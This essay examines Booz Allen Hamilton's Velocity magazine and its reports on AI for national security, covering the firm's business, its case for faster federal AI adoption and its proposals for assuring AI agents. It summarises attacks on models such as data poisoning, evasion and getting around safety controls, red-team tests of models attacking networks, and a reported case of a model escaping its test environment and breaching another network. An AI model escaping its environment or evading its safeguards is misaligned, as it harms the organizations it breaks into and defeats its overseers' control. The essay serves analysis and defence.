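# Booz Allen Hamilton's Velocity magazine and its publications on AI for national security

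## What Velocity is, who writes it and what the firm sells

Velocity is a magazine about technology in the US federal government. Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that earns most of its revenue from US defense and intelligence agencies, has published it since October 2022. The fifth and latest volume, V5, came out in the summer of 2026. Booz Allen's engineers and executives write most of the articles, which cover topics such as AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and military autonomy. The magazine's web page, Booz Allen's *Velocity* (2026), describes the subject as how technology is "transforming federal missions". Contractors use "mission" to mean the work an agency exists to do. The company also publishes separate reports, including one on Chinese cyber operations and one on Chinese AI models.

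Such writing is known in the trade as thought leadership, meaning articles and reports that a company publishes to show its expertise and shape opinion among its customers. Booz Allen uses the term itself on another page, Booz Allen's *Velocity Magazine*, which invites visitors to sign up for "more of our thought leadership and analysis". An article of this kind may well be right, but its author still has something to sell, so it helps to learn about the company before turning to the magazine.

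### The company

Booz Allen is headquartered in McLean, Virginia. Booz Allen (2026) reported about 31,500 employees and revenue of $11.2 billion for the fiscal year that ended on March 31, 2026. Revenue fell 6.4% from the previous year, which Quartz (2026) attributed largely to slow federal procurement. The customer table in the annual report, as reproduced by edgar.tools, shows that all of the decline came from civil and commercial revenue, which dropped from $4.17 billion to $3.25 billion. Defense and intelligence revenue both rose slightly and now make up 71% of the total, up from 65% a year earlier.

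Revenue fell a further 4.2%, to $2.8 billion, in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, though Edwards (2026), in *Booz Allen Posts $2.8B in Q1 FY 2027 Revenue*, also reported a backlog of $39 billion. On October 23, the company announced revenue of $2.78 billion for the following quarter, according to Ryder (2026), in *Booz Allen Hamilton (NYSE:BAH) Posts Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.28 EPS*.

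Booz Allen calls itself the leading provider of AI services to the federal government. It cites a Deltek report on the federal AI market for 2026 to 2028, from the firm's market intelligence service, GovWin. The report ranks the company first by AI-related contract obligations (the money agencies commit under contracts) in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, with work for seven departments. The ranking does not measure how well the systems worked, and it ends before the fall in civil revenue. The company was making the claim before the report came out. It called itself "the largest provider of AI-related services" in an event announcement in November 2023. A month later, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Rozanski, 2023), which chief executive Horacio Rozanski presented to a group of senators, began with much the same words.

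### The issues and their dates

Booz Allen seems to have dated the covers of the first two volumes a year ahead, so it is easy to cite the wrong year. The cover of V1 reads 2023 and that of V2 reads 2024, but the copyright lines inside read 2022 and 2023. ExecutiveBiz (2022) reported the release of V1 in October 2022. V2 dates from 2023. Its opening letter looks back on generative AI's year in the headlines, and in November 2023 the company held a public event with the same title as the volume's cover story.

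| Issue | Appeared | Main subject | Presented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | October 2022 | Trust in digital society | Susan Penfield, then chief technology officer |
| V2 | 2023 | AI | Susan Penfield |
| Special edition | May 2024 | Ten emerging defense technologies | Brian MacCarthy, head of technology scouting and ventures |
| V3 | February 2025 | Linked technologies, the "modern flywheel" | Bill Vass, chief technology officer |
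| V4 | Fall 2025 | Physical AI, which learns in simulation and acts in the real world | Bill Vass |
| V5 | Summer 2026 | Cybersecurity against attackers who use AI | Brad Medairy, president of the National Cyber business |

Penfield introduced V1, Booz Allen's *Rebuilding Trusted Relationships with Emerging Technologies* (2022), as the first issue of an annual publication. It covered topics including post-quantum encryption, F-35 fighter software and the metaverse. The magazine was also used in hiring. ClearanceJobs' *Quantum Computing, Digital Twins, the Metaverse* describes the first issue and invites readers to join the company and add their own voice. V2, Booz Allen's *The Age of Principled AI* (2023), was the AI issue, with pieces on topics including code-writing programs and satellite tracking by linked language models.

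The special edition came from the Tech Scouting team, which watches startups and early-stage technologies, advises government clients and serves the company's venture capital arm. The team picked ten technologies it expected to matter within one to three years, from AI accelerator chips to hypersonic weapons, and named promising startups in each field. MacCarthy, who headed both the team and the venture capital arm, called the edition "a needs report—not a hype report", according to Defense and Munitions.

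Booz Allen still called the magazine annual in its press release on V3. Vass had succeeded Penfield by then, and the issue centered on his idea of a flywheel, a cycle in which real-world data feed simulations, simulations train models, and the deployed systems bring back more data. Vass announced a new format and "several issues annually" with V4, Booz Allen's *From Sim to Field* (2025). The front cover is labeled V4, but an inner title page in the same file is labeled V4.1 and has a misspelled subtitle, so V4.1 is probably a leftover from production and not a separate issue.

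The magazine is no longer annual by the company's own account, but issues have not appeared as often as promised. Two numbered issues came out in 2025, and only one had come out in 2026 by the start of December, when the web page still presented V5 as the new edition.

### Authors, editors and the disclaimer

V5, Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (2026), lists fifteen authors from the company. Six work in the office of the chief technology officer, six in the two cybersecurity businesses, National Cyber and Commercial Cyber, two in Tech Scouting and Intelligence, and one in Ventures and Partnerships. Medairy and Andrew Turner of Commercial Cyber wrote the cover story, which describes the threat from AI-driven attacks, and both work in businesses that sell defenses against such attacks. This gives them a commercial interest in the subject, but they also see more attacks than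 an outside journalist would.

Several people have written for more than one issue. Sahil Sanghvi, of the chief technology officer's staff, co-wrote V1's cover article on trust and wrote about AI coding in V2 and trust in AI agents in V5. Meghan Hauser, technical lead of the scouting team, worked on the special edition, then covered silicon photonics in V4 and, in V5, zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing the data behind it. Haluk Saker, a senior vice president who led the redesign of the government's campsite-booking site Recreation.gov, wrote about hiring engineers in V1 and the company's software platform in V4. Vass, who worked at the Pentagon, Sun Microsystems and Amazon's cloud business before Booz Allen, contributes columns as well as letters. Senior executives have often written the last page, including Rozanski in V1 and V2 and Matt Calderone,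 then chief financial officer, in V4.

Technical people sign Velocity's articles, and the marketing organization helps produce them. The editorial staff of V5 includes a lead for marketing strategy, and the credits thank colleagues from the brand, media and legal departments. John Conley, managing editor of V4, became executive editor of V5.

Articles by Booz Allen staff fill most of the magazine. Each issue also features people from outside the firm, usually in interviews, and many interviewees run companies that work with Booz Allen. The V3 press release mentions "commentary and interviews with partners like NVIDIA, Reveal AI and Workera". V5 added a survey in which Booz Allen and the research firm Market Connections asked just over 100 federal officials 14 questions in April 2026.

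From the first issue, the magazine has carried a note that the ideas are those of the individual authors and "do not necessarily represent the firm's views". In V2 the company added that references to products or companies are not endorsements, and V4 keeps both statements. V5 has no such note in its opening pages or masthead.

The disclaimer matters more for some articles than for others. An article by two engineers on code generation commits the company to very little. But there is little difference between the author's opinion and the firm's when the chief financial officer writes in V4 about what "our company" will invest in, or when the president of a business unit sets out in V5 how cyber defense must change.

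### From principled AI to American leadership

The contents pages of V2 now seem typical of their period. Under the heading "Equity", an article by John Larson and Ramon Hill proposed four pillars for "a Diverse, Equitable, and Inclusive AI-Driven Future". Other articles covered climate resilience and the environmental impact of computing. Even the article on satellites told developers to comply with ethical guidelines such as the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights. The first contents page quoted Navrina Singh, founder and chief executive of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. She hoped that responsible AI would become "the cornerstone of all AI".

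Singh was an outside expert with ties to Booz Allen, which had announced in May 2023 that its venture arm was investing in Credo AI. She also sat on the panel at an event that Booz Allen hosted with the magazine Fast Company on November 6, 2023. A Defense Department adviser on responsible AI also spoke there, according to Cooley's *The Age of Principled AI* (2023). Booz Allen presented the event as a response to President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a week earlier.

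In the cover story, *The Age of Principled AI* (2023), Larson and Geoff Schaefer judged calls to pause AI development "not only untenable but undesirable". In their view, agencies could go ahead provided they acted responsibly.

By V4 the administration and the magazine's vocabulary had both changed. Calderone (2025), in *Accelerating Mission Outcomes Through Tech Investment*, drew on the Trump White House's AI Action Plan and wrote of ensuring American AI leadership. A full-page advertisement promoted the company's report on Chinese cyber operations. V4 and V5 have no department for equity, climate or the environment, and no feature on services to citizens, which both V1 and V2 had. They cover drones, wireless networks, chips, software and cyber defense.

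The timing suggests that politics in Washington drove the shift, but other things changed in the same two years. Vass replaced Penfield. The new format has about seven pieces an issue, down from fifteen in V2, which left less room. Civil revenue shrank, and the magazine moved toward the customers who were still spending. Some of the old language also outlasted the inauguration. The release on V3, a month later, still mentioned accountability and "ethical standards". Larson, who co-wrote the equity article, was executive editor of V4. Trust has remained a theme from V1 to V5, though the word now appears mostly alongside engineering and proof and much less often alongside fairness.

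### Products, investments and partners

In May 2026 the company's priorities were to grow faster in cyber and defense technology, earn more from its own intellectual property and make more use of partnerships with technology leaders, according to Quartr's *Booz Allen (BAH) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). All three subjects appear in the magazine.

Vellox is the company's family of AI-based cybersecurity products. One of them, Vellox Reverser, automatically takes malicious software apart and suggests countermeasures. In his V4 column, Saker uses it as proof that the company's shared development platform works. He says the product went from concept to production in about six months, and that a new developer can now start in 70 minutes instead of three weeks. These are the company's own figures, with no outside check. The page after the column is a full-page advertisement for Vellox Reverser.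 Booz Allen launched the wider Vellox suite at RSAC 2026, a security industry conference. V5, published that summer, is entirely about cybersecurity, and Medairy's opening letter mentions the company's new "agent-powered cybersecurity".

The investments go through Booz Allen Ventures. In July 2025 the company raised its commitment to the fund to $300 million, and Calderone counted 17 companies in the program, including makers of satellites, quantum hardware and tools for detecting deepfakes. Some articles cover technologies that the fund also invests in. V4 urged federal agencies to prepare for AI-RAN, the use of AI in mobile radio networks, and in 2026 the fund invested in ODC, which builds such networks.

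Booz Allen also has a partnership, a looser tie than ownership, with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm. V5 includes an interview with Raghu Raghuram, a managing partner at a16z and former chief executive of the software company VMware. The interviewer is Bryce Pippert, Booz Allen's executive vice president for ventures and partnerships. They discuss Raghuram's career and why governments want their own AI infrastructure, then turn to the difficulty of getting a new defense technology from prototype to regular use. Raghuram says that invention is only the start and that startups need partners who can reach customers. Pippert says the two firms have been working on this, and asks, "Why was Booz Allen the right partner for this moment?"

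Raghuram replies that a16z knows how to find and build companies but is "not built to deliver those technologies directly into government". He says Booz Allen has the agencies' trust and knows how they adopt technology. Asked for an example, he names Ulysses, which makes robotic vessels that work on and under the sea, and mentions "our newly announced investments" in it. Booz Allen is to match the vessels to military needs and guide the company through government adoption.

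This argument is plausible in general. Many startups do fail between a successful demonstration and a purchase order, and a contractor with long experience of procurement could help them get from one to the other faster. But the interview gives no evidence that Booz Allen has done so. Raghuram says that the partnership "is just beginning", and he describes success in five years as clear cases of startup technology in use inside the government, which the partners have yet to produce. Pippert, whose job is the partnership, unsurprisingly does not ask what each side earns from it or what an agency might lose by finding its startups through a contractor that has invested in some of them.

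The summary at the end of the interview discloses that a16z "is partnering with Booz Allen". The connection is easier to miss a few pages later, where Booz Allen's article on zero-knowledge proofs cites rising "investor quality" as a sign that the technology is maturing. Its example is a company with money from "top venture funds, including a16z".

V4 has a similar interview. Randy Yamada, the vice president for autonomy, talks to Brandon Tseng, co-founder of the drone and autonomy company Shield AI, and near the end asks how the partnership with Booz Allen has helped. "It's been fantastic working with Booz Allen," Tseng answers. He also makes points that a federal reader could use. He says that thousands of drones are lost to jamming in Ukraine each month, and warns that autonomy is about as hard as landing a rocket from space. He wants the Pentagon to describe problems and let companies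 propose solutions, instead of writing detailed requirements first. That is a serious position on procurement, and adopting it would also make it easier for Shield AI to sell what it has already built.

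## The argument that agencies must adopt AI faster

Tseng's complaint about procurement is one version of an argument that Booz Allen's leaders have made since at least 2024: federal agencies take too long to adopt new technology, and with AI the delay has become dangerous. No single article contains the whole argument, but several publications together give these steps:

1. China and other rivals are adopting AI quickly and using it against the United States.
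2. Attackers who use AI can take over a computer network in minutes.
3. Federal agencies need days or weeks to patch software, and months or years to buy it.
4. So agencies must adopt AI sooner, and must decide in advance which actions it may take without waiting for a person.

Buying AI sooner and delegating more decisions to it are separate changes, and evidence for one doesn't always support the other. An agency that cuts its purchasing time from two years to six months will still fail to stop a six-minute attack if a person has to approve every response.

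### Competition with China

In *Booz Allen Hamilton CEO*, an essay for Fortune, Rozanski (2024) adapted Ronald Reagan's slogan "Peace Through Strength" into "Peace Through Speed". He argued that the old acquisition system suited weapons that stay in service for decades, such as the B-52 bomber. AI and other new military technologies change within months or weeks, so he wanted a system that rewards companies for delivering results sooner.

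Rozanski (2025) went further in V3. In *Catalyzing America's Innovation Power*, he asked the government to become an early adopter that will "tolerate bugs and not-quite-there-yet products" in return for a say in how they develop. He compared this to the first iPhone, which people bought although it was far from perfect. The comparison works for office software but much less well for weapons or benefit payments, and Rozanski does not say which federal work can tolerate bugs. His main example is quantum computing, where few agencies yet depend on the product.

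By December 2025 he was describing a contest over who has the best technology, whose technology the world adopts, and who uses it best for national security. "This is a race," he told The Washington Times (2025). "And one country is going to win." On a panel that month, recorded in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), he said the United States was ahead on technology but China was "going all in" on adoption. He opposed a patchwork of state AI laws and said the United States could not win by slowing itself down.

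Rozanski's evidence on adoption was that developers had built more derivative models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, than on any other model, and that some Silicon Valley companies used them because they were cheaper. This evidence is about the worldwide market for models and does not show how fast Chinese ministries or the Chinese military are adopting AI. He did not compare the two governments.

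Another panelist, Emil Michael, gave better evidence of American slowness. Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said his department of three million people was "vastly under utilizing AI" compared with the general population. By contrast, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said of his command's AI tools that "we're satisfied with where we are", though he was still working on policy and on getting everyone to use them.

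The company's most detailed work on China is the 86-page report Booz Allen's *Breaking Through*, which came out in September 2025. Its analysts reviewed 350 reports of Chinese cyber operations since 2022 to explain how China can operate so widely and for so long. They named four multipliers of Chinese cyber power:

- abuse of trusted relationships, for example through a compromised supplier or software update
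- attacks on edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, that connect a network to the internet
- AI
- disputes over attribution, meaning who carried out an attack

The analysts wrote that AI was "turbocharging" Chinese operations but was still "in its early stages", according to The Washington Times (2025). In one modest example, a Chinese group used ChatGPT in late 2024 to write anti-American articles in Spanish, which Latin American media then published. More strikingly, 85% of the known zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) that Chinese hackers have exploited since 2021 were in edge devices. The report therefore mainly recommends securing edge devices and suppliers, attributing attacks faster and coordinating with allies, most of which an agency could do without buying any AI.

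Analysts outside the company agree that China moves fast. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes some of that speed to legislation that makes companies hand newly found vulnerabilities to the state. Faster American adoption of AI would not cancel that advantage. At least one Chinese operation that used AI is also well documented. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in late 2025 that a group had used Claude against more than 30 organizations, and said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

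### Attacks in minutes

Medairy and Turner of Booz Allen make the case about attackers in V5's cover story. Their best-known figures compare a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's network, with a simulated attacker run by AI. The attacker took six minutes to gain full control of the network, while the team took 45 minutes from the first alert to the incident commander's approval of a response.

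Both numbers come from research for Vellox Striker, a product that imitates AI-driven attackers so that customers can test their defenses. The product page, Booz Allen's *Look the adversary in the AI*, shows the two timelines side by side. The simulated network has four machines. Every step in the human timeline falls on a round number, and the company names no organization, sample or number of trials, so the 45 minutes may be more illustration than measurement. Rozanski used the same product to make the point on television in May 2026. He compared human-led security to an alarm that goes off after the burglar has left, according to Fox Business' *Booz Allen CEO warns AI-driven cyberattacks outpace human defense* (2026).

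In this illustrative timeline, most of the delay comes after detection. The first alert arrives after 30 seconds. An analyst picks it up at five minutes and asks to isolate the affected machine at 30 minutes, and the commander approves at 45 minutes. If the commander had approved such requests in advance, the response would still have taken half an hour. To stop this attacker, software would also have to do most of the investigating. Medairy and Turner want AI agents to take over much of that work.

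Their other figures come from outside the company:

| Measure | Time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-supported system finds 13 exploit chains | 26 seconds | MIT and University of Naples |
| Attackers spread from the first machine to others | 34 minutes, fastest 4 | ReliaQuest, a security company |
| Attackers start removing data, fastest quarter of intrusions | 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 a year earlier | Palo Alto Networks, a security company |
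| A typical firm patches its software | 10 to 14 days | none given |

The figures from the two security companies are more useful than the simulation because they describe real attacks, although both companies sell defenses. The Palo Alto study covers more than 750 incidents from 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*, but the 1.2-hour figure applies only to the fastest ones. Most breaches still succeed because of "preventable gaps in visibility and security controls", according to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), and closing those gaps is largely ordinary security work.

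The 26 seconds is the time taken to find ways to attack, which is different from carrying out an attack. Medairy and Turner acknowledge this difference in their most dramatic example. Senator Mark Warner, citing a briefing from the head of the National Security Agency, said that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorized test. A US official confirmed to the Associated Press only that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems, and added that identifying vulnerabilities is different from exploiting them. The magazine article includes the official's remark, but Booz Allen's web summary of the article quotes Warner and omits it.

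For *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), Booz Allen engineers had 18 American and Chinese models attack a live, defended network and scored them from the network's logs. About two-thirds reliably got in without a stolen password, but only Mythos went on to take full control. Almost every model could find a flaw that the testers had planted, but only Anthropic's leading models found a real, previously unknown one, and only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Chinese models trailed the leader. Most of the others stopped just short of a full takeover when they worked alone. The engineers found that fairly simple supporting software closed that gap for less capable models, and they expect most models to manage a takeover alone within six months.

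This report is much stronger evidence than the Striker timeline, though Booz Allen again launched a product alongside it. The product, Vellox Labs Guile, lures attacking AI agents away from real systems (Smith, 2026, *Booz Allen*). The company says such methods cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests.

Rozanski had told the Reagan panel that attacks by AI agents with essentially no human involvement were a threat for 2026, and events have largely proved him right. The September report cites a July case in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's production network. It also cites August reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Real attacks do not yet typically take only six minutes, but agencies have good reason to plan for one that does.

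### Slow patching and slow buying

The patching time in the cover story is a rough guess about private firms. A better figure for the government comes secondhand from *Attackers Operate at Machine Speed*, a blog post by the security vendor Kiteworks. According to the post, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, works to a 15-day deadline for fixing critical vulnerabilities, and an earlier Booz Allen report found 60% of them still open at the deadline. CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* covers a Booz Allen report that concluded attackers had adopted AI faster than governments and companies had for defense.

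AI can shorten some of these delays. Medairy and Turner note that Microsoft used it to find and patch more than 500 vulnerabilities in a few months. They also say that AI cut malware analysis from as much as 10 days to minutes in Booz Allen's tests. Booz Allen's *New agentic AI product stops malware in minutes, not days* makes this claim for the company's own Vellox Reverser. But finding flaws faster creates more repair work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing found about 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first month, and Medairy and Turner expect that clearing such a backlog while fending off attacks will take two to three years of steady funding. Some old systems cannot be patched at all.

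The publications make strong claims about procurement but include few measurements. In Booz Allen's *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025), Tseng says that government-funded development tends to move ten times slower than development a company funds itself. This is a vendor's estimate, but the buyers seem to agree that progress is slow. Michael said that the Pentagon had introduced AI eight years earlier and "sort of didn't make progress".

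### Deciding in advance

Medairy and Turner do not want to take people out of cyber defense. They want people to make more of their decisions before an attack, and they sort responses into three tiers:

- **Low risk:** software acts alone, for example by quarantining a suspicious file.
- **Medium risk:** software prepares the action and one person confirms it, for example when revoking a user's credentials.
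- **High risk:** people decide, but they follow a script with triggers that the organization has set beforehand.

Lawyers, compliance staff and senior leaders would agree on the tiers together and rehearse them in exercises that simulate fast attacks. This is the article's most practical proposal because it saves time where time is lost in the Striker timeline and leaves a record of who authorized what. Paparo described a similar rule for the military, under which it would rely more on machines the more defensive the task and keep human control over offensive operations.

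The main difficulty is false alarms. An automatic response to a mistaken alert can cut off a legitimate user or service, and Medairy and Turner concede that detection at most organizations "isn't reliable enough". They give no false-alarm rates and no results from an agency that has used the tiers. The middle tier may also be too slow, because in the company's timeline an analyst needs five minutes to pick up an alert, which leaves one minute to confirm anything before the attack succeeds.

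The authors anticipate part of this objection. They warn that AI tools inside an outdated operating model "will enable the wrong decisions faster", and that the model "has to change before the technology can deliver". They recommend improving the data that reaches analysts, merging the teams that run and defend networks, and settling who may authorize what. This advice is sensible, but it weakens the case for haste, because an agency that followed it would have to do a lot of organizational work before its AI tools were of much use.

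The company is more impatient in the September report. It calls for binding deadlines by which energy, water, health care and other critical sectors must show that they can contain AI-driven attacks. It also wants trusted agents to take limited defensive actions on their own, such as patching exposed flaws at the edge of a network. It forecasts that attackers will keep the advantage for now, but that it will begin to shift back to defenders within one to two years, at least for organizations that adopt AI. That would be a good reason to hurry, but the company does not explain how it arrived at this timeline.

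### Radios, drones and software

V4 applies the argument to the tactical edge, the places where forces operate with weak or no network links. *Driving Missions at the Edge with Commercial Innovation* (Christou, Congdon and Bolka, 2025) opens with a scenario in which enemy surveillance units approach a forward base. With ordinary 5G equipment, the commander must either keep transmitting and risk detection or shut the radios down and lose track of what is happening on the battlefield. In the scenario, an AI-run network lowers its power and reshapes its coverage within seconds, so some communication continues undetected by enemy sensors.

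The scenario is hypothetical, and the authors report no field trial of it. They still tell agencies to start pilots "immediately", partly because China holds a large share of the world's mobile network market and the United States has only a short time to influence 6G, the next wireless standard. Booz Allen stands to gain if agencies agree, because it is developing algorithms and security for an NVIDIA-led project to build such networks. But a pilot is a fairly cheap way to find out whether the idea works, and the authors acknowledge that AI in the network gives attackers new targets.

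Tseng has more evidence, since Shield AI's aircraft have flown in Ukraine. He says that its V-BAT drone can stay up for more than ten hours and fly hundreds of miles into territory where jamming disables other drones. His argument for speed is that Ukraine has talked of a million-drone army, China is likely to build one too, and the United States cannot train enough pilots to match them. But he also says that trust "doesn't come from a single demo", and his company sends engineers to work beside the troops who use its aircraft. This work is slow and expensive, and buying the drones sooner would not remove the need for it.

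The article on software development makes the largest claims and offers the fewest measurements to support them. In *Agentic Development Decoded*, Haidar, Stone and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents can automate nearly every phase of building software, from gathering requirements to running the finished system. They give no performance figures, saying that any would be out of date by publication. They promise "a real-world case study" in the introduction, but the case begins with the word "Imagine". A Booz Allen team then modernizes a grant program's 20-year-old software within a few months, and approval times fall from three or four months to 30 days or fewer.

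The same paper acknowledges problems in actual pilots. Agents without access to the right code and policies gave polished answers that needed rework, and some agents that had looked promising broke down in regular use. Adoption was "spotty" even where tools were available, according to the company's internal research. The paper advises agencies to measure their current processes before investing, since nobody can show a return without data, but it provides no data on returns itself.

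### What federal officials told the company

The cover story draws on the online survey that Booz Allen and Market Connections ran in April 2026, whose respondents make or influence federal decisions on IT and cybersecurity. The main results, from the magazine and from Booz Allen's *AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (2026), were these:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Concern about AI-accelerated attacks on their agency in the next 12 to 18 months | 79% extremely or very concerned |
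| Can AI defenses keep pace with AI attacks? | Yes 36%, no 13%, unsure 50% |
| Readiness to use AI defenses | Fully prepared 6%, substantially 25%, partially 48%, early stage 20%, not yet a priority 2% |
| Biggest barriers to AI defenses (choose two) | Integration with existing systems 56%, tool reliability or accuracy 52%, skills 36%, budget 33%, policy uncertainty 17%, showing a return 5% |
| Use of AI agents | In production 7%, piloting or testing 51%, planning to deploy within a year 22% |
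| Confidence in deploying agents securely | Extremely 3%, very 25%, moderately 50%, slightly 19%, not confident 4% |
| Most critical risks of agents (choose two) | Exposure of sensitive data 56%, unauthorized actions 50%, manipulation by attackers 37%, decisions nobody can audit 34%, cascading failures 22% |
| What would most raise confidence in agents (choose two) | Better monitoring 56%, playbooks 44%, a record in similar agencies 42%, clear governance 38%, outside certification 20% |
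| Who is accountable if an agent fails? | Program owner 26%, IT organization 22%, unclear 22%, AI governance office 21%, security or risk office 10% |
| Biggest obstacles to zero trust in industrial control and similar systems (choose two) | Old equipment 56%, fragmented governance 44%, staff shortages 37%, ill-fitting deadlines 29%, need for constant operation 19%, poor visibility 15% |

Between 81% and 85% of respondents were also very or somewhat concerned about four of the five kinds of AI-enabled threat they rated. The fifth was insiders who use AI to do more damage. The magazine gives the figure for that threat as 81% and the separate summary gives it as 72%, and the company does not explain the difference. Nearly a third of respondents chose threat detection and behavioral analysis as the area where AI would help defenders most in the near term.

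With about 100 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, and the company does not say how it chose the officials. The 79% figure measures how many officials were worried, not how often such attacks happen, and the news in the spring of 2026 gave them many reasons to worry. The 6% is also less alarming than it looks, because the questionnaire defined "fully prepared" as having AI-based security systems in active use, so an agency with excellent conventional defenses and no AI could not have qualified.

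Medairy and Turner conclude from the answers on barriers that integration and unclear rules on when AI may act hold agencies back "above all". Their summary leaves out doubts about whether the tools are reliable or accurate, which 52% of respondents chose, while only 17% chose policy uncertainty. Some of the delay is sensible caution if those doubts are justified, and if not, vendors could answer them by publishing error rates.

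In the survey, 58% of respondents said their agency had already piloted AI agents or put them into regular use, but only 28% were very or extremely confident that it could deploy them securely. At least for agents, adoption seems to have moved faster than officials' confidence that they can control the technology.

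## The argument that trust in AI comes from engineering and proof

Booz Allen's authors consistently reply to officials who doubt they can control AI agents that engineers can build trust into a system. They argue that testing a large language model is not enough to justify relying on it, because nobody can predict everything it will do. In their view, an agency can still control the system around the model, including what the model may read, which tools it may use and who can stop it. For the most critical parts of that system, they argue that mathematical proof can provide guarantees that testing cannot. The goal is assurance, meaning evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system will behave as required.

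The company did not start with this whole argument. In late 2024 it was mainly concerned with protecting models from attackers.

### Protecting the model

Four of the company's AI specialists wrote Booz Allen's *Securing AI* (2024), a white paper that came out in December of that year. They describe five kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data to change the model's behavior | Check the integrity of the data |
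| Malware | Hides malicious code in model files | Scan the files with tools made for them |
| Model evasion | Alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it | Train the model to withstand or recognize such inputs |
| Misuse of a language model | Gets around its instructions and safety controls | Filter and limit prompts, or monitor outputs |
| Data leakage and model theft | Extracts the training data or the model itself | Use statistical methods that hide individuals' data |

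In one such attack described in the paper, two people fooled the Shanghai government's facial authentication system and stole $77 million from the tax system. The paper also mentions "unexpected output" as a risk of commercial AI tools, but none of its five categories covers a model that goes wrong when nobody is attacking it.

The paper divides responsibility among several executives. The chief information officer sets policy, the chief risk officer oversees it, the chief technology officer manages development, and the chief information security officer protects the systems in use. AI security engineers, a new specialty, help all of them. A Gartner survey cited in the paper shows the weakness of this arrangement. In it, 93% of IT and security leaders were at least somewhat involved in managing the risks of generative AI, but only 24% said they owned the job. The paper calls for defined responsibilities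 but doesn't name one person who should answer for a failure. Officials in the 2026 survey were still divided over who that should be.

It also tells buyers not to rely on the model's developer, who may care more about industry compliance than about one customer's use. It advises them to add their own layer of security, perhaps with an integrator's help. Booz Allen is an integrator and could benefit from this advice, but the advice is reasonable.

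How much an organization should do depends on the kind of model it uses. Every organization needs to assess the risks and plan how to govern them. Most should also run security tests and use red teams, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. An organization that uses an off-the-shelf office assistant needs to do little beyond the minimum, while one that adapts an outside model should also scan the model's files and inspect the data used to adapt it.

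### From the model to the system

By the summer of 2026, Booz Allen wanted security "embedded into every layer", as Medairy wrote in *Competing Against Time* (2026), the opening letter of V5. Lebert, Nguyen and Sanghvi (2026) give the fullest account of what this involves for AI in *How Can You Trust Agentic AI?*, later in the same issue. They argue that the old routine of training a model, testing it and then deploying it suited systems that stayed the same. An agent picks its tools and data as it works and may coordinate with other agents, so the same model can behave very differently from one task to the next. They want agencies to evaluate the whole system and to keep doing so while it runs.

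This is partly a change of emphasis. The 2024 paper already recommended several layers of defense and continuous monitoring, and the V5 authors thank one of its writers, Matt Keating, for his contributions. But they start from a broader list of risks:

- **Privacy:** an agent reads or reveals information that it shouldn't.
- **Security:** attackers manipulate the agent, its memory or its tools.
- **Performance:** the model invents facts, reasons badly or gets worse over time, and the errors matter more because an agent acts on them.
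- **Resilience:** one component fails and disrupts dozens or hundreds of agents that depend on each other.

Their main defense against the first two is zero trust, a security approach in which every user, device and program must prove its right to each access. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. When an agent works for a person, its access depends on both identities, so nobody can use it to reach files they couldn't open themselves. The authors acknowledge that zero trust is not enough, because it does nothing about flaws in the model.

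They spread the remaining safeguards over five stages. During risk assessment, the agency limits what agents can access and remember, and makes sure someone can shut them down. During design, it defines good performance in measurable terms and decides which actions need human approval. Development includes tests under realistic and hostile conditions. Deployment starts with low-risk work under close human review, which the agency can relax as the system proves reliable. The last stage, "future-proofing", means building the system so that the agency can replace the model, and having separate audit agents repeat sensitive operations to see whether they get the same result.

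Most of this is good practice, but Lebert and colleagues describe no agency that has followed the whole plan and give no figures on how much any safeguard reduces failures. They also rely heavily on monitoring for unusual behavior, which the 2024 paper had warned is much less useful for AI because a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing is wrong. The later article recommends automated anomaly detection without explaining how to deal with that problem.

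The paper sums up its approach by saying that the best way to ensure trusted performance from an agentic system is to "never trust it". This oversimplifies, because the agency still has to trust the software that enforces permissions, the monitoring tools and the people who review the results.

### The comparison with fly-by-wire aircraft

Lebert and colleagues take their main example from aviation. Pilots of older airliners moved the control surfaces through cables and rods. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer reads the pilot's controls and sends electrical signals to the devices that move the surfaces. When digital versions reached airliners in 1987, many people doubted they could trust a computer with their lives. Engineers responded by running several computers in parallel and making them different from one another, so that one fault would not stop them all. They also set limits that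 the aircraft will not exceed, called a "flight envelope", made the aircraft's responses predictable, and strictly controlled software changes. Regulators kept checking the results. Fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320 are now among the safest ever built.

The flight envelope is the most persuasive part of the comparison, but it depends on physics. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and an airframe can break under too much load. Engineers can calculate these limits and confirm them in flight tests. Sensors measure how close the aircraft is to each limit, and the computer can block a command that would cross it.

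Software can set similar limits on parts of an agent's work. For example, it can stop an agent that processes grant applications from approving more than a set amount or opening tax records. But no sensor measures whether the agent has treated an applicant fairly, or whether its summary left out a fact the official needed. The agent could stay within every written limit and still do the job badly. As tasks become more open-ended, these limits prevent less of the possible harm.

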